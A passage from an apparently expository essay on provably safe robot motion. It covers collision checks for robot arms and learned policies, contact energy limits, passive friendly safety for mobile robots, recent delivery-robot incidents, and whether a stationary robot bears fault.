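When the arm brakes, it slows down along its planned path, so it cannot dodge, but the program never has to find a new path quickly. Once the way is clear, the arm speeds up again along the same path if each step passes the check. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, developed the method further and suggest that people can also predict such an arm more easily. In Beckert and colleagues' trials, the check often alternated rapidly between safe and unsafe, which slowed the arm just enough to keep the two spaces apart.

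### Where a person's hand could be

Both the arm and the person have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. Beckert and colleagues use capsules with a radius of 0.1 metres for the person's upper arms and forearms, and 0.3 metres for the torso and head. Each radius then grows at 1.6 metres per second, the upper-body speed assumed in ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety devices around machines. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to finish its motion and stop, the capsule around a forearm grows from 0.1 to 0.58 metres in radius.

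The arm's own capsules must cover everywhere its links go. The ends of a link move along curves, but the program replaces each curve with a straight line and widens the capsule to make up for the difference. If the acceleration of a point never exceeds $\alpha$, then in $T$ seconds the point strays from the line by at most

$$\frac{\alpha T^2}{8}.$$

At 5 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds, this comes to 2.5 centimetres. Checking two capsules for overlap is quick because the program only has to compare the distance between their central lines with the sum of their radii.

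These capsules are the three-dimensional version of the growing discs, and they overestimate a person's movement in the same way. For pedestrians, Liu and colleagues used a narrower prediction, the overlap of two regions, one based on a maximum speed and the other on a maximum acceleration, since both limits apply to a pedestrian.

Beckert and colleagues' more detailed model of a person also has separate predicted regions, based on limits to acceleration, speed and position. Their program checks the arm against each region and accepts a motion if the arm avoids at least one of them. Checking against the regions' overlap instead would permit more motions, since an arm can touch every region without touching the overlap, but separate checks have the advantage that every shape remains a capsule.

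### A speed limit for unexpected movements

Beckert and colleagues' main requirement, which they call the stationary criterion, is that at every moment either the arm is clear of the space the person could have reached or all its joints are at rest. This is passive safety for an arm, and how well it works depends on the prediction of the person's movement.

They tested the criterion with two predictions of human movement. The first covered every movement a person could make, however abrupt. This made the arm difficult to work with, because the person had to stand 2 to 3 metres away to avoid slowing it. The second used the limit of 1.6 metres per second, which restricted the arm much less. But a hand can move faster than that, and when the participant's hand did, it was not always clear that the arm had stopped before the person could reach it.

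Beckert and colleagues combine two guarantees. If the person moves at 1.6 metres per second or less, the arm stops before contact. If the person moves faster, the part of the arm they reach may still be moving, but no faster than a set limit, such as 0.25 metres per second. That figure comes from an earlier edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which applied it only to the tool at the end of the arm. Beckert and colleagues apply it to every link because a person may bump into any part of the arm. At any instant, a link rotates about some axis at a rate $\omega$ and slides along it at a speed $v$. Its fastest point is therefore the one furthest from the axis, at a distance $d$, and moves at $\sqrt{v^2+(\omega d)^2}$.

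They tested the method on a real arm while six cameras tracked markers on the person's body. The published recording covers only a few seconds, and there is no count of stops or contacts. The trials therefore show that the program is fast enough for a real arm but provide little evidence of how often people touch the arm. The guarantee also depends on the cameras detecting everyone nearby. In Pereira and colleagues' version, the arm carries out its fail-safe manoeuvre if a sensor fails or if the tracking system cannot confirm that it has detected everybody.

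### Speed and separation monitoring

Industry has a similar rule called speed and separation monitoring, under which a robot may keep working near people as long as it slows or stops before they can reach it. Zanchettin, Ceriani and colleagues (2015), in *Safety in human-robot collaborative manufacturing environments*, wrote the rule as a limit on the arm's speed, drawing on the safety standards of the time. In its simplest form, the limit is

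$$d\ \ge\ v\,t_b+K\,t_b.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between a point on the arm and the person, $v$ is the speed at which that point moves towards the person, and $t_b$ is the longest time the arm may need to stop. $K$ is the person's assumed speed, which is 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres per second closer in. An engineer can add distance for measurement errors and the thickness of the links.

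Like the formula for mobile robots, this one adds the distance the robot covers while stopping to the distance the person covers in the same time. The details differ:

| | Speed and separation monitoring | Formula for mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement while braking | $v\,t_b$, as if it kept its full speed | $v^2/(2b)$, as its speed falls steadily |
| Person's approach | $K\,t_b$ | $V\,v/b$ |
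| Delay before braking | Part of $t_b$ or of an added margin | One more cycle of acceleration |
| Direction of the robot's motion | Only movement towards the person counts | Every direction counts equally |

Suppose a point on an arm approaches a person at 1 metre per second and can brake steadily to a stop in 0.2 seconds. The industrial formula requires 0.20 metres for the arm and 0.32 for the person, or 0.52 metres in total. The formula for mobile robots, with the same assumed speed for the person, requires 0.42 metres, plus another 0.02 metres if the arm makes a decision every 0.004 seconds and can accelerate as hard as it brakes.

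The industrial formula is stricter about braking but more lenient about direction. An arm moving sideways or away from a person has no speed towards them, so it may keep moving even when they could reach out and touch it before it stops. This lets the arm finish useful work near people. Beckert and colleagues' check rules out such contact with a moving arm, provided the person moves no faster than assumed, because it compares all the space the arm sweeps through with all the space the person could reach.

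Zanchettin and colleagues' controller repeatedly finds the largest fraction of the programmed speed that satisfies the limit for every link. A fraction of zero always satisfies it, so the controller can always stop the arm. They tested it on a robot with two seven-joint arms. Six joints are enough to place a hand in any position and orientation, so the seventh lets each arm move its elbow out of the way while its hand continues with the task.

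Many factories use a simpler version, in which the robot stops whenever anybody enters a fixed zone. Pereira and colleagues compared this with their own verified method in a user study on three separate days, and the verified method reduced the time the robot stood still by 36 per cent. Participants felt safer as they gained experience with either method, but they came to understand the robot's movements better only with the verified one. This understanding matters because a person who misreads the arm may move in ways that make it stop more often.

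A robot can also move faster with a fixed zone than with growing discs if the zone has an outer ring in which the robot only slows down. Liu and colleagues simulated their mobile robot with such a zone, based on the standard for personal care robots. In the dense crowd, the robot averaged 0.10 metres per second, twice its speed with the growing discs. They suspect that the outer ring explains the difference, because their version of the growing discs always made the robot brake when it detected a possible collision.

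The rule now has a firmer place in the standards. The requirements for robots that work with people used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the second part now includes the specification's material and covers three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Pereira and colleagues list a fourth type from an earlier edition, a monitored stop whenever a person enters the workspace. The outline in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* shows that the new edition still covers monitored standstill as a safety function.

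### A shield for a learned policy

The methods so far check the motions of an ordinary planner, but the same check can be applied to a learned policy. A policy is a function that maps the robot's current observations to an action. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves the policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward for success. The resulting policy may work well even if no one can prove that it avoids people. A shield therefore checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it cannot verify as safe.

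Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield for a simulated six-joint arm. The policy's action sets a target position for each joint, up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its current position. Because these targets vary continuously, the shield cannot check every possible action and remove the unsafe ones, as some earlier shields could with the short lists of actions in board games or lane changes.

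Thumm and Althoff's shield therefore lets the policy choose any target and checks the motion towards it as the arm moves. The policy chooses a new target five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second, and each check takes about half a millisecond. The higher rate matters because a person moving at 2 metres per second, the assumed maximum, covers 0.4 metres between two of the policy's decisions, so a target may become dangerous after the policy has chosen it. If a check fails, the arm brakes along its path, then continues towards the target if a later check succeeds.

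The arm brakes much harder in a fail-safe manoeuvre than in ordinary motion, which keeps the required distance short. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.23 seconds to stop within the fail-safe limits, but would need 1.1 seconds within the gentler limits for ordinary motion. A person could move 0.45 metres in 0.23 seconds and 2.3 metres in 1.1 seconds, so gentle braking would keep the arm at a standstill whenever anybody was at the table.

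Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and another without it, for 6,000 attempts each. The human movement came from a recording of a real person walking up to the table and using a wrench. In one experiment the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path, but the arm could always reach its goal by going round or waiting.

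| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: collisions while the arm was moving | About 20% of attempts | None |
| Random goals: success at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way: collisions while the arm was moving | Almost every attempt at first, later about 25% | None |
| Person in the way: success | Did not learn to reach the goal | Learned to go round the person |

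With random goals, the shielded arm failed in about 35 per cent of attempts. It ran out of time in 25 per cent, mostly because the person blocked its path. In the other 10 per cent, the person walked into the arm while it was at rest, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. The shield fully satisfied passive safety despite these contacts. The person's movements were prerecorded and could not respond to the arm, so a real worker might have avoided some of them.

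Thumm and Althoff do not report how often the shield intervened. Two policies with the same success rate could rely on braking to very different degrees, and a policy that triggers the shield constantly would be slow and tiring to work beside. Counting interventions would also help measure how much the policy had learned about people.

### How replaced actions affect training

A shield changes the experience a policy learns from. Without one, an attempt ends as soon as the arm hits the person, so the policy rarely gets experience of the later part of the task. When the person stood in the way, nearly all of the unshielded policy's attempts in the first half of training ended in a collision. The shielded arm stopped and then continued, so the policy had time to learn the way around the person.

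The advantage depends on the task. With random goals, the unshielded policy learned slightly faster despite its collisions, probably because the robot never came near the person in many of its attempts. Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unshielded policy a large penalty for each collision and letting it make decisions more often, but neither change improved its training.

The training program stores the action that the policy proposed, together with the state that the arm actually reached. If the policy reaches for a target behind the person and the shield stops the arm, the stored example shows an action that failed to bring the arm to the target. The reward is −1 for every step until the arm reaches its goal, so the policy learns that such actions waste time but gets no signal that they are dangerous. A policy trained this way may come to depend on the shield, and the experiments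 provide no evidence that the shield could be safely removed after training.

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) describes an earlier shield for continuous actions. The policy chooses the parameters of a whole trajectory that ends in a stop, as RTD-D's planner does. If that trajectory might hit something, the shield replaces it with the nearest one it can verify. The robot may then steer past an obstacle where Thumm and Althoff's arm would slow down and wait, and the policy gets feedback from a useful motion instead of a halt. However, the shield has to find the replacement while the robot is moving, and its developers designed and tested it only for stationary obstacles.

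Recent methods for learned controllers often aim to make safety violations rare without ruling them out. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) tests one such method on five control tasks, including two in which a robot pushes or moves objects. In the cube task, the method reached the goal safely in 97.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.8 per cent for Fast-LeWM, and reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 9.9 to 1.1 per cent. In a harder pushing task, violations fell from 26.1 to 15.4 per cent. The improvement is large, but that rate would still be unacceptable if the robot were in contact with a person's hand instead of an object.

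### Contact below an injury limit

Some tasks, such as handing over a tool or helping somebody to stand, require contact with people. A rule that stops the arm before every possible contact makes these tasks slow or impossible. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines safety as either avoiding a collision or ensuring that any impact is harmless. The corresponding approach in industry, power and force limiting, allows a robot to be moving on contact if the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit.

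Early versions waited for a contact and then stopped the arm. This reduces the pressure afterwards, but it is too slow to reduce the first peak of force much. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, instead limit the arm's energy before contact. Their program, SARA shield, keeps the check from Thumm and Althoff's work but accepts a motion if, for every link and every part of the body,

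$$\text{no contact is possible}\quad\text{or}\quad E\le E_{\max}.$$

$E$ is the kinetic energy that the link could bring into the contact. The limit $E_{\max}$ depends on the body part, the shape of the link and whether the person could become trapped. If the arm hits a hand that is against a table, the hand cannot move away and has to absorb the blow. Experiments on skin damage found that sharp objects cause critical injuries to a free hand only at 5 to 20 times the speed that injures a trapped one.

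The table gives the limits for a hand and the corresponding speeds for an example effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, which the arm had at the point of contact in one of Thumm and colleagues' tests.

| Part that hits the hand | Limit, free hand | Speed | Limit, trapped hand | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s |
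| Edge | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

When the hand is free, a wedge is allowed more energy than a blunt surface because the two sets of limits describe different degrees of harm. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, and the limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. A contact within the wedge limit should not cause a serious cut, but it could still hurt.

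The conversion also shows why a fixed speed limit is unreliable. At 0.25 metres per second, this arm would carry 0.13 joules. That is well below the limit for blunt contact with a hand, but more than six times the limit for an edge against a trapped hand and above the 0.11-joule limit for a face.

### Recognising when a person could be trapped

SARA shield treats a contact as possible trapping unless it can rule this out. A person can be caught between the arm and a fixed surface, such as a table, or between two links of the arm. For a fixed surface, the program can rule out trapping in any of three ways:

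- The part of the body cannot reach the surface in time.
- The gap between the link and the surface is always wider than that part of the body.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface.

The last condition has to cover every point, because a link can rotate so that its nearest point moves away from a table while another part moves closer. The program also considers body parts together when they could touch. Two stacked hands fill a wider gap than one, so the program adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their limits.

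Thumm and colleagues measured how much these distinctions matter by recording six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under different rules, compared with an arm that ignored people.

| Rule, with a blunt tool | Progress compared with an unrestricted arm |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
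| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible (passive safety) | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as possible trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, distinguishing trapping from free contact | 92.6% |

Requiring a full stop before every contact therefore reduced the arm's progress by about 40 per cent. Most of the improvement with SARA shield came from permitting gentle contact, and recognising free contacts added another 10 percentage points. The people could not react to the simulated arm, but a trial with a real, moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7 per cent for SARA shield and 55.9 per cent for passive safety.

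Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a certified force sensor, using four tool shapes and setting the sensor to imitate the stiffness of five parts of the body. No measurement exceeded its limit. For free contacts, they let the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy it transferred from how high the pendulum swung. These values also stayed within the limits.

### Why stopping may not release a trapped hand

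Stopping may also be insufficient when a robot arm traps someone, because an arm that halts while pressing a hand against a table may keep pressing. The ISO standard therefore has one limit for the peak force in the first half second and another for the steady force that follows. SARA shield controls only the peak force, so it needs a separate reaction to relieve the pressure. In the tests, this reaction took up to a tenth of a second to begin.

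A passively safe arm should be at rest before it touches anybody, so it should not press a hand against a table unless the person moves faster than expected. But a person can still become trapped after the arm has stopped, for example if they reach into the gap between the arm and a table and a sleeve catches. The arm was at rest at the moment of contact, so it has met the criterion. The check then rejects every further motion, even one that would open the gap, because the person's hand is already within the arm's reach. Pereira and colleagues' planner does not let the arm move backwards along its path either. If the person cannot pull free, somebody has to release them by hand or override the check. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers the prevention of trapping as well as minimum separation distances, and an arm that satisfies only the distance rule still needs a way to release a trapped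 person.

Energy limits can also be applied to learned policies. SARA shield grew out of Thumm and Althoff's work on reinforcement learning, and its developers designed it to run beneath any controller. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes filters that change a learned command only as much as needed to keep contact forces within limits. It also describes energy tanks, which give the robot a budget for the energy it may put into its surroundings. This limits an impact even if the controller's estimate of an object's stiffness is wrong. Thumm and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind did not account for where the person was or whether they could be trapped, and therefore had to keep the budget very low.

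All these limits concern energy from the robot. Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a painful contact. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules, which is more than the limit for a blunt contact even if the robot arm is standing still.

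## Leaving other people room to avoid the stopped robot

A robot can cause a collision by stopping where somebody cannot avoid it. Passive motion safety does not rule this out, because its check ends when the robot comes to rest. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot may "go kamikaze" in this way.

The formula for mobile robots allows a robot to stop very close to a person. Suppose the two approach each other, each moving at 1 metre per second, and the robot starts to brake at 1 metre per second squared when they are 1.51 metres apart. It stops after 1 second, 1 centimetre in front of the person, who is still walking. The guarantee holds because the robot is stationary, but anyone who needs half a second to react will walk into it.

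### A delivery robot in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot got in the way of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, as he rode his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked suddenly. Chaney was accelerating to get round it and ran into it.

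The company said that a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way to them had instead made the robot obstruct Chaney. According to the company, the robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, its "fail-safe state". On this account, the collision complied with passive safety. Chaney also said, in ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), that the robot then backed into him. If it did, the second contact broke the guarantee, because the robot was moving.

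By the time the robot sensed Chaney beside it, stopping may have been its best remaining option. The mistake was moving into his path. Preventing such collisions therefore requires limiting where a robot may go, not only checking that it can stop.

Serve Robotics says it set its robot's braking to about half the acceleration of gravity, or 4.9 metres per second squared, to match pedestrians, bicycles and cars. This helps a person following the robot at the same speed, since both need the same distance to brake, but the person also needs time to react. At 1.5 metres per second, someone who reacts in half a second covers 0.75 metres before braking, so they must be at least that far behind the robot. If the robot instead cuts across the pavement in front of them, it does not move away from them as it brakes, so they need their full stopping distance of 0.98 metres, including reaction time.

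### Waiting for the other party to brake

Passive friendly safety is the reply that Maček and colleagues gave to this objection when they defined passive safety. It adds the requirement that the other party have had enough time or room to avoid the robot. They define a safe state as one from which at least one braking manoeuvre stays free of collision until

$$T_b+T_{ob},$$

where $T_b$ is the time the robot needs to stop and $T_{ob}$ is the longest time that any moving object nearby needs to brake. For passive safety, the manoeuvre only has to stay free of collision until $T_b$.

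Their example is a robot at a railway track. A train 600 metres away is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 60 seconds and 900 metres to stop. Passive safety permits the robot to drive onto the track, because the robot can stop there within 1 second and the train would arrive after 20. Passive friendly safety forbids it, because the track would have to stay clear for 61 seconds, the robot's stopping time plus the train's.

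Maček and colleagues admit that their definition is conservative. If the same train were 1,200 metres away, it could stop in time, but the definition would still keep the robot off the track. The definition uses the 40 seconds the train would take to arrive at constant speed, and doesn't account for the train covering less ground as it brakes. They suggest that a planner could refine the check by using the braking ability of the object that would hit the robot.

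### Adding the other party's stopping distance

Mitsch and colleagues make the check less conservative by measuring distance instead of time. They assume that the other party takes at most $\tau$ seconds to react and can then brake at $b_o$ or harder. Someone moving at the top speed $V$ travels $\tau V$ before reacting and $V^2/(2b_o)$ while braking. The robot adds both to the distance it needs for passive safety:

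$$D>\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}+\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon(v+V)\right)+\frac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V.$$

If people react within 0.5 seconds and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, each of the two new terms adds 0.50 metres for the robot at walking pace.

| Robot at walking pace | Passive safety | Passive friendly safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to accelerate at 1 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.70 m |
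| Distance needed to set off from rest | 0.10 m | 1.10 m |
| Maximum speed with an obstacle 1.25 m away | 0.77 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The extra metre has a large effect in a corridor because it leaves the robot only 0.25 metres for its own movement and the person's approach. The robot would cover 10 metres in 13 seconds at 0.77 metres per second, but would need well over a minute at 0.13 metres per second.

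The added distance also depends heavily on what the designer assumes about other people:

| The other party | Added distance | Total at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 1 m/s² | 1.00 m | 2.70 m |
| The same, but brakes at 4.9 m/s² | 0.60 m | 2.30 m |
| The same as the first, but takes 2 s to react | 2.50 m | 4.20 m |
| The same as the first, but moves at 2 m/s | 3.00 m | 5.80 m |

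Doubling a person's speed doubles the distance they cover before reacting and quadruples the distance they need to brake. An obstacle that cannot move needs no stopping distance, so a robot that can reliably recognise walls does not have to leave this extra room near them.

### What the other party could have done

Passive safety requires the robot to be stationary when a collision occurs, which a recording of the contact can show. Passive friendly safety also requires that the other party could have stopped in time, and a recording of the contact alone is not enough to establish that. It would show a moving person touching a stationary robot whether the person was reading a message or had no time to react.

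In differential dynamic logic, $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ is true after at least one. Passive safety needs only the first operator, because it must hold whatever the robot and the obstacles do. Passive friendly safety needs both, because whatever the robot has done, the obstacle must have at least one way to stop without touching the robot.

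The model behind the growing discs assumes that a person can change velocity instantly, which is cautious for passive safety. But such a person can also stop instantly, so a gap of 1 centimetre would be enough for them to avoid the stopped robot, and every passively safe robot would count as friendly. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a second model for this part of the proof, in which the obstacle takes time to speed up and brake.

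To prove that the obstacle can stop in time, it is enough to describe one way it could do so. Suppose the obstacle is a person who walks straight at the robot at speed $V$, reacts after $\tau$ seconds and then brakes at $b_o$. They stop within a distance of $\tau V+V^2/(2b_o)$. If they were further away than that when the robot stopped, they could have avoided the collision, so the proof only has to compare these two distances.

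The comparison is stricter than the claim requires, because a person too close to stop may still be able to step aside. But someone in a wheelchair on a narrow pavement may only be able to brake.

### The distance at the moment of stopping

The 2016 preprint by Mitsch and colleagues contains two different formal statements of passive friendly safety. The first is in its overview of the safety levels. With brackets added to match the description in words, it is

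$$(v\neq0\rightarrow D>0)\ \wedge\ \Big(\big(v=0\wedge D>\tfrac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V\wedge 0\le v_o\le V\big)\rightarrow\langle\textit{obstacle}\rangle(D>0\wedge v_o=0)\Big),$$

where $v_o$ is the obstacle's speed. The first half is passive safety. The second half means that if the robot has stopped and the obstacle is far enough away, the obstacle can come to rest without a collision.

In this version, the distance appears only in the condition of an "if … then" statement, which is true whenever its condition is false. If the robot stops 10 centimetres in front of somebody, the condition is false, so the formula alone does not rule out the kind of stop that prompted the objection.

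The preprint's detailed treatment instead asserts outright that the distance does not fall below the limit and that the obstacle can stop. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the model allows a person to walk up to a robot that parked long ago. The distance then falls below the limit although the robot has not moved. Maček and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because with growing discs, a parked robot is no longer in a safe state once somebody comes near it.

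A more useful requirement is that every obstacle be further away than $V^2/(2b_o)+\tau V$ when the robot comes to rest. Mitsch and colleagues describe a controller that achieves this. The invariant for passive safety still covers the robot's own stop, and the distance reserved for the other party stays constant while the robot brakes, so it is still available when the robot stops. Anyone who comes closer after that has had the chance to stop.

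An engineer can check this on a recording by measuring the distance between the robot and the person each time the robot stops. In West Hollywood, for example, if the scooter was moving at 2 metres per second, and Chaney could react within 1 second and brake at 2 metres per second squared, the robot should have stopped at least 3 metres from him. Disability Scoop gives no speeds or distances, but it describes the robot stopping suddenly in front of the accelerating scooter, which suggests a much smaller gap.

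### People who do not stop

Passive friendly safety assumes that the other party sees the robot, can brake and wants to avoid a collision. Maček and colleagues propose it only for surroundings where moving objects are "friendly" in this sense and the robot knows something about how they move. Each assumption can fail. A two-year-old may run at a robot out of curiosity. Someone who never looks up from a phone won't avoid the robot, however large $\tau$ is. A person who wants to hit the robot can do so no matter how much room it leaves.

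A designer can allow for slow reactions by choosing a large $\tau$, but the robot then needs more room. In the table above, a robot at walking pace needs 4.20 metres when people have 2 seconds to react, which is more than many pavements and corridors have. The friendly condition only adds to the passive one, so passive safety holds even if the assumptions fail, and the robot will be at rest when the child reaches it.

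The requirement works better for people who are merely careless. Mitsch and colleagues intend it to cover somebody who comes round a corner without looking, as long as they try to stop once they see the robot. For this to work, the robot has to treat the edge of its view as a place where a person may appear. With the values in the example, it should stop at least 1 metre from a blind corner.

Designers can also make it more realistic to assume that people will see the robot. Serve Robotics describes a robot with expressive eyes and visibly pivoting wheels that help people anticipate its movements. The robot's height also follows accessibility guidance to help people with impaired vision. These measures may shorten reaction times, but the company's description includes no measurements that a designer could use to choose $\tau$.

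Visibility also matters long after the robot has stopped. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* reports that a train destroyed a Coco robot in Miami in January, one of several recent accidents involving delivery robots. A stop on a track may pass a distance check because the next train is still far away. But the driver cannot react to a small robot until it comes into view, and at speed that may be too late. On a railway or a fast road, the available stopping distance is therefore the distance at which a driver can see the robot.

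### When stopping in time still does harm

The friendly requirement counts any stop before contact as a success, but hard braking can injure people. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn in front of a city bus. According to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026), the driver braked at once but was too close to avoid the robot. The city's transport company said the braking injured up to nine passengers, some of whom fell or flew out of their seats.

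The bus company's video shows this robot crossing without stopping, so it was not passively safe either. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that the manufacturer, Starship Technologies, blames a misreading of the traffic lights and a faulty light sensor. The company regards such incidents as rare. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), it said its robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries and crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times.

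The injuries would have been much the same if the robot had stopped in the road and the bus had halted just short of it. $b_o$ should therefore be the deceleration the other party can safely reach, which may be far less than its brakes can deliver. Suppose a bus travels at 10 metres per second and its driver reacts in 1 second. It needs 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but 60 metres if the driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared to protect standing passengers. If the robot leaves only 20 metres, the bus can still avoid hitting it, but braking that hard could injure those passengers.

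The requirement also does not cover obstruction. Disability Scoop mentions that somebody filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire engine on an emergency call in Hollywood within days of Chaney's collision. If the engine has room to stop, the robot has met the friendly requirement, even though the delay could lead to deaths. Similarly, a robot can block a pavement and make a wheelchair user wait. In Chicago, opponents of delivery robots complain that the robots get in pedestrians' way, and ZDNet Korea reports that in February 2026 a city councillor proposed banning them in his ward. A planner would need a separate rule about giving way to address such complaints.

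### Why most planners leave the requirement out

Vaskov and colleagues considered a stricter definition for RTD-D that would give others enough space to brake or swerve. They left it out because it would require assumptions about how other people respond to the robot, such as their reaction time or whether they behave rationally. They added that a designer willing to make those assumptions could potentially adapt the method. Liu and colleagues wrote that REFINE could accommodate a rule that leaves surrounding vehicles time to stop, but omitted it to keep the paper simple.

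The first reason matters more. Passive safety also assumes a limit on people's speed, but that is easier to justify than the limit on their reaction time that passive friendly safety requires. A proof of passive friendly safety is therefore more likely to rest on a false assumption.

The planner itself would need only a modest change. RTD-D already checks that the stopped robot stays clear of obstacles until $t_f$, the end of the planned period. Extending that period by the time other people need to react and brake would enforce Maček and colleagues' definition.

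People around the electric vehicle move at up to 1.5 metres per second. If they react in 0.5 seconds and brake at 1 metre per second squared, they need up to 2 seconds to stop. Adding 2 seconds to $t_f$ raises the sensing horizon in Vaskov and colleagues' theorem from 19.7 to 32.7 metres. Most of the increase is unnecessary, because the theorem assumes that the vehicle drives at top speed for the extra 2 seconds, when it is stationary. People can approach by only 3 metres in that time, so the distance the vehicle needs rises from 13.9 to 16.9 metres.

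Alternatively, the planner could use the distance check and require 1.88 metres of free space around the vehicle when it stops. This would reject fewer trajectories than growing the discs for 2 more seconds, which requires 3 metres.

On a motorway, the rule would change which stops the planner accepts. A car that brakes in its lane gives the driver behind some room, because it keeps moving forward until it stops. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second and brake equally hard, a driver who reacts in 1 second needs a gap of 25 metres. A friendly version of REFINE would have to check that gap before accepting a plan, and might have to find another lane or slow down earlier.

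### Controllers that enforce it

Mitsch and colleagues' controller enforces passive friendly safety. It makes the same choices as their passively safe one, but it may accelerate or take a new curve only if the longer distance is available. They verified it in KeYmaera for all values of $b_o$ and $\tau$. Under the passive safety theorem, any robot at rest is in a safe starting state, but here the robot must also start far enough from every obstacle, because somebody who is already too close may be unable to stop in time.

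An existing passively safe planner could also adopt the friendly requirement if a monitor like those Mitsch and colleagues derive checked each of its decisions against the longer distance. Its fallback manoeuvres would have to meet the longer distance too, because a planner that finds no new path carries out the stop it had already planned, wherever that ends.

Maček and colleagues describe a planner for the SmartTer car that can check either level of safety. Like PassPMP, it grows a tree of possible motions, but it tests braking manoeuvres only from the first step of each motion. To enforce passive friendly safety, it must continue the test for $T_{ob}$ seconds after the car has stopped. They simulated the car at junctions, in traffic lanes and in a car park, where it reached its waypoints and avoided head-on collisions. But they do not report which level of safety the planner used, so we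 cannot tell from the simulations how much the friendly requirement slowed the car down.

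## Whether a stopped robot is at fault

Passive motion safety concerns a robot's speed at the moment of collision, but several researchers draw a conclusion about responsibility from it. After defining "not-at-fault", Liu and colleagues add that a stopped car is not responsible if another vehicle runs into it, and Michaux and colleagues repeat the point. Mitsch and colleagues start from blame in their intuitive definition, which calls a robot safe if it can never be to blame for a collision.

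A robot can't owe damages, so "the robot is at fault" is shorthand for saying that the people who designed or operate it should have made it behave differently. If the robot was stationary at the moment of contact, that may be good evidence that they did nothing wrong, but it isn't proof.

### Why a stationary robot looks blameless

If a robot was stationary when a collision occurred, the other party must have moved into it. The other party also seems to have made the last decision, because they kept moving after the robot had stopped. Similarly, in negligence law, a later act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a person's conduct and an injury, so that only the later actor is liable. This normally happens only if the later act was voluntary and was not something the first person should have guarded against.

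There is also a practical argument for judging fault by whether the robot had stopped. Vaskov and colleagues point out that no planner can prevent other cars on a motorway from ramming the robot's car, but it is still possible to say who would be at fault. Doing so requires a rule that someone can check, and the robot's log records its speed at contact.

Insurers already use rules of this kind. Caselaw.Ninja's *Collusion at Fault Rules* reproduces Ontario's, which set a driver's share of the fault without regard to the weather, the visibility or what pedestrians were doing. In a rear-end collision, the driver behind bears 100 per cent of the fault. But these rules do not bind a court hearing a negligence claim, and Nolo, a legal information site, warns that small details can completely shift liability even in a rear-end crash. Ontario therefore has a quick way to settle insurance claims and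 a slower one to decide who was negligent. Being easy to check is a good reason to use a rule for settling claims, but it doesn't mean the rule assigns fault correctly.

### Four collisions with a stationary robot

Suppose a delivery robot has stood against a wall for an hour, out of everybody's way, when a cyclist rides into it. The robot was in an ordinary place, and the cyclist had plenty of time to avoid it. In this case, we can reasonably infer that the robot was not responsible from the fact that it was stationary.

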